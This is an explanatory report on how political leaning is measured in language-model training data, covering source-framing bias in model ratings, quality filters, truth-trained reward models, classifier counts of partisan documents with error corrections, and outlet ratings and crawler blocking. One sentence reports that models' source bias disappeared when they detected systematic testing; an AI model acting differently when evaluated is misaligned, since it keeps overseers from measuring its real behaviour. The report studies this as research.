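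Tests of finished models come closer to measuring trust. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate how far they agreed with 4,800 short statements on 24 topics. With no author given, the ratings of every pair of models matched by more than 90 percent on average. When the researchers attributed the same statements to "a person from China", all four models agreed with them less, and the Chinese model Deepseek Reasoner showed the largest drop. It rated its agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence at 85 percent when the author was "a person" and 0 percent when the author was Chinese. Its written reasoning was that a Chinese person should be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China.

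Deepseek Reasoner marked the statement down because it didn't match the politics the model expected of the author, so the lower score isn't a judgement about the author's accuracy. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) reports that leading models do the same with political ideology, penalising arguments that conflict with the expected position of their source. An argument for a higher minimum wage might therefore score lower under a conservative magazine's name than under a union's. The paper also found that the effect disappeared when models detected systematic testing, so a developer's published figures could understate the effect.

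*Epistemic Constitutionalism* argues that removing the effect altogether would also have a drawback, because who makes a claim is evidence when nobody can check the claim directly. A restaurant owners' association that admits a wage increase did its members no harm is more credible on that point than a union that says the same. A good model would use that information without marking an argument down merely because it comes from an unexpected side.

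### What quality filters reward

The quality filter is the only step that gives nearly every page a score that affects training. Developers use that score to decide which pages to keep, and sometimes how often to repeat them, so it serves much of the purpose of a reliability score, though it may not measure reliability.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022) rebuilt the filter OpenAI used for GPT-3. They trained a simple classifier to tell Wikipedia, books and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages, and it got 91.7 percent of test cases right. They then ran it on about 9,900 articles from news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check rates high for factual reporting and 7,700 from outlets rated low. The scores of the two groups did not differ significantly, so a false story written in the style of a newspaper can pass the filter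 as easily as a true one.

Gururangan and colleagues collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers and matched the schools with census data to find out whose writing the filter scores highest. Newspapers from larger schools and from richer, more urban and better-educated areas scored modestly higher. Doubling the median home value, for example, was associated with a one-percentage-point rise in a newspaper's average score, and the factors together explained only 14 percent of the variation between schools.

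School papers from Democratic-leaning counties also scored higher. Cities and areas with many graduates tend to vote Democratic, so this may reflect where the schools are rather than what the students wrote about politics. But a filter that never considers politics could still favour prose from one side's voters. The filter also favours political subjects. Among students' opinion pieces, those wholly about Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food, after controlling for length and pronoun use.

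The result of filtering depends on which text a developer treats as good. In Stranisci and Hardmeier's tests on a sample of Common Crawl, a filter modelled on Wikipedia removed 15.1 percent of sentences naming Western men, while one modelled on Reddit-recommended pages removed 44.6 percent. The word lists and classifiers they tested for offensive language removed less than 5 percent for any group. The choice of reference text therefore matters much more than the choice of which insults to block, but developers rarely explain that choice.

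A developer could publish each site's average quality score and the share of its pages that passed the filter, since it already has both the filter and the pages. It should also name the filter's reference text, and should not describe the scores as a measure of validity. OpenAI's filter dates from 2020 and developers now use others, but even a newer filter trained to recognise good explanations could fail to distinguish a correct explanation from a mistaken one.

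### Training for truth

A developer could try to avoid these problems by scoring text for truth instead of style. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested whether that would be politically neutral. They used reward models, programs that score possible answers during post-training so that the language model learns to give the higher-scoring ones. They trained reward models of three sizes on each of four collections of true and false statements: facts from Wikipedia, school science questions, questions that tempt people into common misconceptions, and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods written by GPT-4 and Gemini.

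The researchers then had these 12 kinds of reward model score 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score. The larger models usually leaned further left than the smaller ones. Three reward models that other developers had trained on ordinary human preferences also leaned left.

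Fulay and colleagues looked for obvious explanations for the tilt. Political content made up about 2 percent of the misconceptions collection and less than 1 percent of the others, and they had removed it before training. They also considered whether false statements and right-leaning statements share a style, such as more frequent use of "not". To test this, they trained a very simple model that uses only short sequences of words. The model showed a similar tilt on the facts written by GPT-4 and Gemini, so style may explain the tilt there, but it did not reproduce the pattern on the other three collections.

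The lean varied by topic. Adding the overall effect to each topic's own effect gives left-leaning statements on labour unions an advantage of 0.23 on the reward models' own scale, and right-leaning statements on the death penalty an advantage of 0.15. Right-leaning statements also did slightly better on taxes. On the minimum wage, left-leaning statements led by only about 0.01.

One possible explanation is that the training is biased in some way. Communications of the ACM's *Identifying Political Bias in AI* describes two ways this could happen. Even carefully chosen collections of facts may not be fully objective, or the models may already associate truth with certain political views, and training on facts then strengthens that association. Either could lead a reward model to prefer left-leaning statements that are no more accurate than right-leaning ones.

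The other reading is that one side's statements are more accurate, so a good judge of truth would not score the two sides equally. A right-leaning statement that denies humans are warming the climate and a left-leaning statement that denies nuclear power is a low-carbon source of electricity are both false and deserve low scores. If the right-leaning half of the collection contains more errors like these, the reward models could be correct to score it lower.

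Uneven accuracy may explain some of the lean on climate, but it doesn't explain the biggest differences well. Whether unions deserve more power and whether the state should execute murderers are largely questions of values rather than fact. The effect of model size doesn't show whether accuracy causes the lean, because larger models learn both more facts and more associations from their pretraining text. Fulay and colleagues leave open whether training for a goal other than truth would produce the same lean. GPT-3.5 also wrote all the political statements, and it may have made one side's more persuasive or more careful.

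A better test would first have fact-checkers of different political views rate the statements for accuracy, then compare only left-leaning and right-leaning statements that they agree are equally accurate. If the left-leaning statements still scored higher, accuracy could not be the reason.

If conservative news outlets get lower reliability scores on average than progressive ones, the scores may be biased or the outlets may make more mistakes. The same is true if progressive outlets score lower. Forcing the averages to be equal would hide any real difference. A developer could calculate each outlet's accuracy twice, once on non-political facts such as sports results and once on political claims. An outlet that did badly on both would probably be careless. If an outlet did badly only on political claims, readers would want to know who had decided which claims were true.

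### An accurate source with a slant

Even a perfect accuracy score would not measure the most common kind of slant, the choice of what to report. Suppose there are 20 established facts about the effects of a minimum-wage increase. Ten help its supporters, such as the number of workers who got a raise, and ten help its opponents, such as the number of restaurants that cut their hours. If one outlet reports only the first ten and another reports only the second ten, both could score perfectly on accuracy.

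| Outlet | Facts that help supporters | Facts that help opponents | Facts it gets wrong | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1.0 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.9 |

Outlet A gets the better score although its account is much more one-sided. Dong and colleagues' definition produces this result by design, because it does not penalize a site for leaving out facts.

The harm this does depends on how the developer uses the score. If a model trains on equal amounts of text from both outlets, 70 percent of the facts it encounters help supporters of the increase. Weighting each outlet by its accuracy raises that only to 71 percent. But dropping every source that scores below 0.95 removes outlet B and raises the figure to 90 percent. Everything left in the training data is true, but the developer has removed most of the opponents' case along with one wrong number.

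A developer could try to correct for this by also scoring coverage, the share of each side's facts that an outlet reports. Outlet A would score 90 percent for one side and 10 percent for the other. But someone would first have to list the relevant facts and decide which side each one helps, and people with different politics would draw up different lists. The developer could also balance the mixture by adding an equal amount of text from an equally accurate outlet with the opposite selection. Both outlets would have an accuracy score of 1.0, so the developer would need a separate measure of leaning to know that they offset each other.

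## Measuring leaning document by document

The most direct way to measure leaning is to label each document in a large random sample as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and count each group. Tanise Ceron, Dmitry Nikolaev, Dominik Stammbach and Debora Nozza did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, which they have since revised heavily. The latest version, from 2026, covers six corpora and reports how much left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in each.

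### Sampling and labelling

The corpora are too large to label in full, so Ceron and colleagues used reservoir sampling, which gives every document the same chance of selection in one pass through the data. For Dolma 3, Ai2's pretraining mixture for Olmo 3, the program kept the first 500,000 documents. After that, it added the *i*-th document with probability 500,000 ÷ *i*, each time replacing a random document already in the sample. The researchers took 200,000 documents from each of the other corpora, except for a set of about 255,000 preference examples, which they used whole. They left out code and mathematics and removed documents that weren't in English.

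Two openly available language models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma 4 31B, then labelled each document. "Neutral" covers both documents with no politics in them and political documents that take no clear side. A document counts as left or right if either model labels it that way, and if one labels it left and the other right, Gemma's label is used. The researchers chose this generous rule because they planned to check each document's policy stances later, which would remove some false positives. But the left-to-right ratios use the counts from before that check, so they still include those false positives.

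The researchers compared the classifier's labels with human labels on two test sets. The larger has 2,923 articles from the most-visited American news sites of 2019, which human readers had rated one by one. The smaller comes from 200 Dolma documents that two people marked for stance on eight policy issues. The researchers converted those stances to left or right, which gave 81 left-leaning and 64 right-leaning documents, and excluded the rest. In the table, recall is the share of documents humans called left (or right) that the classifier labelled the same way. Precision is the share of the classifier's left (or right) labels that the humans agreed with.

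| Test set | Label | Human-labelled documents | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | Left | 1,148 | 83% | 59% |
| News articles | Neutral | 1,148 | 65% | 86% |
| News articles | Right | 627 | 80% | 75% |
| Dolma documents | Left | 81 | 97% | 81% |
| Dolma documents | Right | 64 | 85% | 89% |

The human labels are imperfect too. The two people who labeled the Dolma documents had an average kappa of about 0.65, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa ranged from 0.89 on environmental protection to 0.48 on restrictive financial policy. Some of the classifier's mistakes may therefore be on documents that people would also disagree about.

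### The counts

| Corpus | Used for | Documents | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Olmo 3, pretraining | 473,837 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
| Dolmino 3 | Olmo 3, second, shorter run | 188,107 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon 2, pretraining | 194,335 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 174,849 | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
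| Example answers | Olmo 3, post-training | 144,927 | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| Preference data | Olmo 3, post-training | 223,736 | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

On average, the classifier gave a leaning to only 5.4 percent of documents in the four pretraining corpora and 2.5 percent in the two post-training sets. The share with a leaning is even lower across all training text, because the sample leaves out code and mathematics.

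Ceron and colleagues chose three model families whose training data doesn't overlap, so a quirk of one company's corpus can't explain the result. But the corpora are not fully independent, because they draw on much of the same web.

The intervals are narrow because the samples are large. To calculate them, the researchers redrew each sample 10,000 times from its own documents and recorded how much the ratio varied. The intervals therefore reflect only sampling error. If the classifier consistently mislabels documents in one direction, labeling more documents will not reduce the resulting error in the ratio.

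### Correcting for missed documents

On the news articles, the classifier found 59 percent of the left-leaning documents but 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. If it does the same on Dolma 3, it misses a larger share of left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, and the true left-to-right ratio is higher than 1.77.

Precision and recall give a simple correction. The observed share multiplied by precision is the share of documents that the classifier correctly labelled left. The true share multiplied by recall is the same quantity, so:

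*True share = observed share × precision ÷ recall*

The corrected figure for the left is 3.84 × 0.83 ÷ 0.59, or 5.4 percent. For the right, it is 2.17 × 0.80 ÷ 0.75, or 2.3 percent. The corrected ratio is therefore about 2.3. The rates from the Dolma test set give a ratio of 2.2, so both tests suggest that the published ratio is too low.

The formula is exact only if both rates hold for the corpus, and precision almost certainly doesn't. Recall depends on how well the classifier recognises left-leaning documents. Precision also depends on how many neutral documents it classifies, because it may mislabel any of them as left-leaning. The original news collection had 2,659 neutral articles, but the test used only 1,148. The classifier wrongly labelled 14 percent of those as left or right, and about 18 percent of all its left and right labels in the test were mistaken. If the test had included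 the other 1,511 neutral articles, and the classifier had mislabelled them at the same rate, 29 percent of its left and right labels would have been mistaken. Dolma 3 has about 15 documents labelled neutral for every one labelled left or right.

The Dolma test set can't settle the question because it has no neutral documents. The classifier's 97 percent precision for the left on this set means only that it rarely mistakes a right-leaning document for a left-leaning one.

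### Why neutral documents matter most

The classifier labelled 94 percent of the Dolma 3 sample neutral. If it mislabelled 1 percent of a group that size as right-leaning, the errors would add 0.94 percentage points to the right-leaning share and make up more than two-fifths of the published figure of 2.17 percent.

A better correction uses the false positive rate, the share of documents without a given leaning that the classifier labels with it anyway. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it from a simple identity:

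*Observed share = recall × true share + false positive rate × (1 − true share)*

Solving for the true share gives:

*True share = (observed share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)*

Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator and have used it since the 1970s. *AuAu* (2026), an audit of authoritarian leanings in language models, applies the same formula to the labels of its automated judge.

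Nobody has published a false positive rate for Dolma 3, so the table shows the formula's results for several hypothetical rates, using the recall from the news test.

| False positive rate, left | False positive rate, right | Corrected left share | Corrected right share | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 6.5% | 2.9% | 2.2 |
| 1% | 1% | 4.9% | 1.6% | 3.1 |
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 5.7% | 0.9% | 6.3 |
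| 2% | 0.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% | 1.4 |
| 2.5% | 0.25% | 2.4% | 2.6% | 0.9 |

All of these rates are far below the 14 percent of neutral news articles that were labeled left or right, yet the left-to-right ratio ranges from 0.9 to 6.3. The last row, in which the right has a small majority, is hard to believe because nearly two-thirds of the left labels would have to be wrong, but only about one in nine of the right labels. A left surplus in Dolma 3 is therefore likely, but its size is much less certain than an interval of 1.73 to 1.82 implies.

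*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest handles the same problem when it estimates the share of views that go to rule-breaking posts. If one view in a thousand is of such a post, a false positive rate of 0.1 percent makes about half of the detected violations false. As a rule of thumb, Pinterest corrects the estimate once the false positive rate reaches a tenth of the measured share. For right-leaning documents in Dolma 3, that threshold would be about 0.2 percent.

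Corrections like this can change results a lot. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) used a model to search 2,977 British police logs for four kinds of vulnerability, then adjusted the totals based on human review. All four estimates fell, mainly because many of the model's less certain flags were wrong.

The error rates also have to be measured on the same kind of documents they are applied to. A neutral news article is usually about politics and easy to mistake for a partisan one, whereas a neutral document in Dolma 3 is more likely to be something like a hotel review. The rate at which the classifier mislabels neutral news as partisan is far too high to hold for the whole corpus, because the classifier labeled only 6 percent of Dolma 3 as partisan, including any mistakes.

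### Why an earlier version found larger ratios

An earlier version of the study, which used Olmo 2's training data, reported ratios from 2.3 to 12. The latest version reports ratios from 1.66 to 6.28. Both the corpora and the classifier changed between versions, so it isn't obvious which caused the difference.

The earlier classifier was a compressed version of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. On news articles, its recall was 66 percent for both sides. The new pair of models finds a smaller share of left-leaning articles and a larger share of right-leaning ones, which alone would lower the ratio of left to right. In a 200,000-document sample of the older Dolma, Llama labelled 4.3 percent of documents left and 1.6 percent right, a ratio of 2.7. Dividing each share by the classifier's recall for that side leaves this ratio unchanged but raises Dolma 3's from 1.77 to 2.25. The new models' uneven recall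 could therefore account for about half of the difference between the two datasets' ratios.

Llama also mislabelled texts as left more often than as right. It labelled 5.6 percent of right-leaning news articles as left, but only 1.4 percent of left-leaning ones as right. It labelled 14.1 percent of neutral news articles as left and 5.5 percent as right, so a collection made up entirely of neutral articles would appear to have 2.6 left-leaning articles for every right-leaning one. When Ceron and colleagues tried it on political speeches, it labelled about a fifth of the moderate right-wing ones as left.

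The earlier version includes the openings of documents drawn at random from each label, which make the mistakes easier to picture. Of the ten neutral examples from the two pretraining corpora, at least three make conservative arguments and none makes a progressive one. The three are an editorial arguing that Denver's proposed minimum wage of $13.80 would price entry-level workers out of the market, a Thomas Sowell column against a government stimulus package, and a Republican senator's attack on President Biden over inflation. Ten documents are too few to prove much, and these may not be typical, because most are about politics or race, while the researchers' topic analysis found that neutral documents were mostly about subjects such as travel and video games.

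Among the post-training examples, several documents labelled left are a chatbot's refusals, such as one that declines to belittle people for their gender and another that declines to write about sexual assault. A short biography of a Republican state senator is labelled right. If many of the left-leaning documents in Olmo 3's example answers are also polite refusals, the ratio of 6.28 reflects how developers teach chatbots to turn down requests more than it reflects arguments about policy. Such refusals might still affect a model's politics, but a reader who saw only the ratio would assume it came from political arguments.

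### Language models as judges

Using language models to label the documents may be circular. If the models lean left because their own training data did, they may label left-leaning documents as neutral. Rozado's and Schaul's tests support the premise that models lean left, and *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) found that leading models also had a negative bias towards right-wing conservative parties.

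A judge with political opinions can still recognise opposing ones, just as most committed socialists can identify a conservative editorial. Milder text is harder to classify, and a left-leaning judge could err in either direction. The ratio will be too low if the judge treats progressive assumptions as common sense and labels them neutral, or if it sees balanced text as conservative. It will be too high if the judge reads conservative arguments as neutral or labels balanced text left.

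There is some evidence for the last two. *PoliticsBench* (2026) had Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score three test responses, with positive numbers for the left. The left-leaning response averaged 50.1, the right-leaning one −62.3, and the balanced one 15.5. The three judges came from different parts of the models' political range and still agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, so agreement among judges doesn't show that their midpoint is right. However, the test used only one balanced response, which may have leaned slightly left.

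Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, had three small models label 280 tweets about abortion. Human labellers had marked 67.5 percent of the tweets as against abortion, but the models marked only 27.9, 43.9 and 43.9 percent that way. They labelled many of the tweets they missed as neutral, and rewording the instructions never fully fixed this. A classifier that made the same error on web pages would miss a lot of conservative text, but it might miss progressive text as well. These models are also much smaller than the ones that labelled Dolma 3.

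The checks on Dolma 3's classifier suggest the opposite. The published rates for the Dolma test set imply that it labelled 10 of the 81 left-leaning documents as right-leaning, but only 2 of the 64 right-leaning documents as left-leaning. In a test on news, it missed a far larger share of left-leaning articles than of right-leaning ones. If the judges' politics affected these labels, that influence made the corpus look less left-leaning than it is. This is good evidence against the claim that biased judges created the left surplus, though it doesn't cover neutral documents that the judges wrongly labelled left or right.

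A related comparison suggests that models identify the direction of a relationship more reliably than its strength. *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026) compared human and model labels on political news articles to study how an article's tone towards its topic relates to its perceived ideology. On the most partisan topics, all the annotators agreed on the direction of the relationship, but models without special training overstated its strength. Training them on human labels reduced the overstatement but did not eliminate it.

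Judges may also react to names instead of arguments. Vallejo Vera and Driggers, in *LLMs as annotators*, repeated an experiment in which people rated political statements with party names attached. The human raters showed bias only with extreme parties, but the models showed it with other parties too. A classifier might therefore label an article right-leaning because it quotes Republicans. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich article about models that judge a text by its stated author, suggests running each text twice, with and without the source. Researchers could similarly classify a sample of training documents twice, once as written and once with neutral placeholders for the names of parties, politicians and outlets. If the ratio changed much, the classifier would be relying on the names.

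A document's leaning can also be scored without asking a model for a verdict. Ameen and Healey (2026), in *Quantifying Political Partisanship for Cross-Platform Analyses*, converted about 1.3 million posts from the social networks Bluesky and Truth Social into lists of numbers, so that posts with similar meanings had similar numbers, and sorted the posts into 36 clusters. They rated each cluster by the news outlets its posts linked to, using outlet scores from the website AllSides, which range from −2 (far left) to +2 (far right). They then drew a line from the centre of a left-leaning cluster to the centre of a right-leaning one and scored each post by its position along the line.

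This method replaces the judge's opinion with AllSides' opinion, which anyone can look up. But the score may reflect a document's topic rather than its leaning. If left-leaning outlets write more about climate change, a post that criticises climate policy could score as left-leaning. Agreement between methods with different weaknesses would be more convincing than either result alone. Ceron and colleagues also found more text from the left in their count by news outlet, which relies on human ratings.

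Human judges have the same problem, because they have political views too. Two American undergraduates rated the news articles, and a third person settled their disagreements. If all three misplaced the centre in the same way, the classifier's precision and recall would look fine, but its ratio would still be wrong.

### What the ratio leaves out

The ratio counts documents, not the tokens a model trains on, so a two-line comment counts as much as a 5,000-word essay. With 1.77 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one, both sides would supply the same amount of text if left-leaning documents averaged 700 tokens and right-leaning ones about 1,240. If left-leaning documents were longer on average, the imbalance in tokens would exceed the published ratio. Length varies a good deal in this kind of data. In the earlier version, left- and right-leaning documents together averaged 778 tokens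 in Dolma and 1,757 in Dolmino, the more selective collection. A developer can count tokens as easily as documents, so there is little reason not to report both.

The ratio also ignores centrist text. Ceron and colleagues say that a centrist position is itself an ideology, but they group centrist text with recipes and match reports because even experts struggle to separate ideologically neutral writing from apolitical writing. Suppose two corpora each have 200 left-leaning and 100 right-leaning documents, but the first has 50 centrist documents and the second has 2,000. Both have a left-to-right ratio of 2, but left-leaning documents make up 57 percent of the political text in the first and 9 percent in the second. Training on the second would also expose a model to many more arguments for compromise.

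An English-only count leaves out the other languages in a multilingual model's training data, where the balance could be very different. It also places all English text on one left-right scale. The examples in the earlier version include a Nigerian group's endorsement of President Buhari, which the classifier labelled right, and a letter to a Japanese newspaper about nuclear power, which it labelled left. Neither fits easily on a scale that the researchers tested mostly on American news.

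In preference data, a left-leaning answer marked as the worse of two could move the model to the right, so a useful count would report the leanings of preferred and rejected answers separately.

### What a sound measurement would report

The main thing missing from the published figures is a human check on a random sample of the corpus, including documents labelled neutral. Dobi and colleagues estimate their error rates this way, from the same kind of random sample as the measurement itself, because a convenient test set can give the wrong rates. The calculation is easy. Suppose a developer labels 500,000 documents and has people read 6,000 of them, with these hypothetical results:

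| Classifier's label | Documents | Read by people | Actually left | Actually right | Actually neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 20,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 30 | 170 |
| Right | 10,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 820 | 140 |
| Neutral | 470,000 | 4,000 | 40 | 24 | 3,936 |

The classifier's uncorrected ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents is 2. To correct it, the developer scales each row up to its full size. This gives 21,100 left-leaning documents, with 16,000 from the first row, 400 from the second and 4,700 from the third. The same calculation gives 11,620 right-leaning documents, so the corrected ratio is 1.8. The 95 percent interval is about 1.6 to 2.1, several times wider than it would be if the developer ignored classifier error.

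Most of that uncertainty comes from the neutral row, where 64 documents represent thousands. Reading more neutral documents would reduce it, but most of them would be things like recipes, with no political content. The developer could instead pick more of the documents that a quick program scores as probably political, then give each one less weight to correct for its higher chance of selection. Pinterest uses this approach to find rare violations.

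Labeling takes a modest amount of computing and reading time. Llama took about a day to label 100,000 documents on a single GPU, so half a million would take five days. One person spending three minutes on each document could read 6,000 in 300 hours. The developer should recruit readers from both the left and the right, have them label the same documents separately, and publish how often they disagreed and in which direction.

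Developers should report error rates separately for left, right and neutral documents, because a correct total can hide large mistakes. In one of Kotte's tests, a model estimated that 43 percent of a set of tweets were hate speech, the same as the human figure. But it had missed 32 percent of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24 percent of the harmless ones, and the errors happened to cancel out. A developer that used such a classifier on a corpus with a different mix would get the wrong total.

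A full report would also list the models that labelled the documents and include their instructions, since changing the classifier changed the results here. It would list the collections and languages left out of the sample, give the ratio before and after correction, and include a second count by a judge with different politics. The interval should combine sampling error with uncertainty about the error rates, as *AuAu* does by resampling both the model's answers and the human-labelled examples. Developers of closed models could publish all of this without releasing their training text. Outsiders would then have to trust the human labels, unless the developer let an independent auditor choose and reread some of the documents.

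## Measuring leaning by the outlet a text comes from

Classifying documents one by one takes days of computing and hundreds of hours of human reading. A faster method is to give every document the rating of the outlet that published it. A program extracts the domain from each page's web address, looks it up in a table of rated outlets, and adds up the documents or tokens on each side. No model has to process the text, so a developer can count a whole corpus instead of a sample. But the method assumes that an outlet's rating fits everything it publishes, and that the rated outlets are representative of the rest of the corpus.

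### How outlets get their ratings

Media Bias/Fact Check, an American website, scores outlets from −10 (extreme left) to +10 (extreme right). Media Bias/Fact Check's *Methodology* gives the formula:

*Score = 0.35 × economic position + 0.35 × social position + 0.15 × balance of news reporting + 0.15 × editorial bias*

At Media Bias/Fact Check, a reviewer examines at least ten headlines and five full stories, and the primary editor has the final say. Policy positions make up 70 percent of the score, so a newspaper can score well to the left or right even if its news reporting is balanced. Suppose its news reporting scores 0, but its editorial page gets +5 for free-market economics, +5 for moderately conservative social values and +5 for slanted opinion pieces. The total is +4.25, which the website labels Right-Center. The method assumes that a reviewer can place an outlet's politics on fixed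 scales, such as an economic scale with a mixed economy at zero. Media Bias/Fact Check acknowledges that its scales mainly suit American politics.

Media Bias/Fact Check's list of outlets isn't a representative sample either. Its *About This Data* counts 4,172 outlets to the right of its "Least Biased" band and 3,206 to the left. According to the website, this is partly because users submit right-leaning sites for review more often.

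AllSides treats bias as a matter of perception. It sorts outlets into five categories from Left to Right and places them on a finer scale. In its editorial reviews, six to nine reviewers from the left, centre and right examine an outlet's recent work, and AllSides averages their scores. In its blind surveys, members of the public rate articles and headlines without knowing the source. AllSides averages the answers within each political group, then averages the groups. The judgements of these reviewers and respondents therefore determine where the centre lies, and AllSides (2025) states that no strictly accurate measurement of bias exists.

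Researchers can also build an outlet's rating from labels on its individual articles. Ceron and colleagues did this in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, using 4,434 labelled news articles from 94 outlets, the same articles from which they drew their classifier's test set. They called an outlet left-leaning if more of its articles leaned left than right, and right-leaning otherwise. They ignored neutral articles, so an outlet with 40 neutral articles, four left-leaning ones and three right-leaning ones would count as left-leaning. This method doesn't require anyone to judge the outlet as a whole, but it depends on about 47 articles per outlet being enough, and it has no category for the centre. Ad Fontes Media, another American rating company, also combines article scores into an outlet score, but it keeps the result as a number.

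These methods can disagree about a single newspaper. Media Bias/Fact Check's *Wall Street Journal* rates the whole paper +4.2, or Right-Center, because its news has little bias but its editorials are strongly conservative. AllSides rates the two parts separately. Its *Wall Street Journal (News)* describes a 2021 blind survey in which 1,195 people rated the news pages Center on average, while its *Wall Street Journal (Opinion)* rates the opinion pages Lean Right. Both parts share the domain wsj.com, so a program that looks up only the domain has to give the same rating to a report on bond yields and an editorial against a wealth tax.

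The opinion pages also show how unstable a rating based on a small sample can be. In 2025 AllSides gave 543 people 12 pieces of content from these pages with the branding removed. The average rating was Lean Left, and Republicans placed the pages further left than Democrats did. AllSides reviewers reassessed the pages that November and confirmed the Lean Right rating.

An outlet's leaning can also change. AllSides (2026) reports that reviewers moved *The Bulwark*, a site founded by conservative critics of Trump, from Lean Right to Left in December 2025. A corpus may contain years of its articles, and the current rating may not fit the older ones.

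### Which outlets let crawlers in

Two studies used such ratings to examine which outlets allow AI companies to collect their text. A website can post a file called robots.txt that lists which pages each crawler may visit. Following the file is voluntary, but earlier research found that the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it.

PSG Consulting's *New Research Shows AI Systems That Shape Public Discourse Face Growing Risk* (2026) announced an analysis of 27 AI crawlers and 153 American news and political outlets, using Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. Centre-left outlets were less than 40 percent accessible to the crawlers, while far-right outlets were nearly 80 percent accessible. The median centre-left outlet blocked all seven of the most important crawlers, while the median conservative or far-right outlet blocked none of them. PSG Consulting concluded that the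 open web available for training is skewed towards conservative and less accurate material.

Rules that name AI crawlers explain only part of this inaccessibility. Centre-left sites blocked a named crawler in about 32 percent of cases, but more than 60 percent of access was closed. For far-right sites, the figures were about 3 percent and more than 20 percent. General rules against all crawlers may explain the rest.

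PSG Consulting, a political consultancy run by campaign strategist Page Gardner, released the study with a pro-democracy group she founded. Dewey Square Group, a Washington public affairs firm founded by Democratic strategists, did the research. The announcement of the study also called for regulation, so a striking result would have helped the sponsors' case. Anyone can still check the counts by downloading the outlets' robots.txt files. The choice of outlets is a bigger concern, because there are only 153 and a different selection could change the percentages a good deal.

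*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025), a larger academic study, found a similar pattern in the robots.txt files of 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check. In this sample, 58.0 percent of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to gather training text, compared with 19.6 percent of left-leaning outlets and 4.1 percent of right-leaning ones. In both studies, outlets on the right blocked least. The studies differ on which outlets blocked most, perhaps because they drew the line between neutral and centre-left in different places.

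But the gap between left and right depends on the rating method. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti repeated the analysis on 15,200 domains using earlier researchers' scores of each site's audience. Those researchers had matched half a million Twitter accounts to American voter records, then scored each domain by whether registered Democrats or Republicans shared it more. On this measure, 7.3 percent of the domains furthest to the left and 7.0 percent of those furthest to the right blocked GPTBot, compared with 18.5 percent of domains with a more balanced audience.

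The left–right gap disappears here, although the comparison isn't exact. The 15,200 domains include many sites that aren't news outlets, and a moderately left-leaning newspaper with a mixed readership would fall in the balanced group. Outlets in the middle blocked most on both measures, so the evidence that blocking removes centrist text is stronger than the evidence that it favours the right over the left.

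### Which outlets are in the corpora

Ceron and colleagues at Bocconi University, the University of Manchester and Princeton matched the web addresses in three of the corpora to their 94 outlets. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures.

| Corpus | Documents from left-leaning outlets | Documents from right-leaning outlets | Left share of matched documents | Left-to-right ratio | Documents per left outlet, relative to documents per right outlet |
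|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefinedWeb | 1.34% | 0.22% | 85.9% | 6.1 | 1.6 |
| Dolma 3 | 1.09% | 0.20% | 84.6% | 5.5 | 1.5 |
| Dolmino 3 | 0.10% | 0.02% | 79.9% | 4.0 | 1.1 |

Most of the imbalance in these shares comes from the list of outlets, so they are weaker evidence of a left-leaning corpus than they appear. The researchers' rule classified 74 of the 94 outlets as left-leaning and 20 as right-leaning. If every outlet had supplied the same number of documents, 79 percent of the matched documents would still have come from left-leaning outlets. The actual share in Dolmino 3 is barely higher. In the other two corpora, the average left-leaning outlet supplied about one and a half times as many documents as the average right-leaning one, a real difference but a much smaller one than 85 percent suggests.

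The researchers report that the surplus is statistically significant in all three corpora. But their test compares the left's total with the right's, and the left would be expected to have the larger total because it has 74 outlets and the right has 20. They didn't test whether the average left-leaning outlet supplies more than the average right-leaning one.

The list covers the most-visited American news outlets of 2019, so its tilt may reflect the fact that the biggest outlets mostly lean left. But labelling each outlet by the majority of its articles exaggerates the tilt, because an outlet where the left has a narrow lead counts the same as one where nearly every article leans left. The ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning is 1.8 to 1 among the labelled articles but 3.7 to 1 among the outlets.

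A better calculation would multiply each outlet's number of documents by the shares of its labelled articles that lean left and right. If an outlet has 1,000 documents in the corpus, and 15 percent of its labelled articles lean left and 10 percent lean right, this calculation would add 150 documents to the left total and 100 to the right. The majority rule adds all 1,000 to the left.

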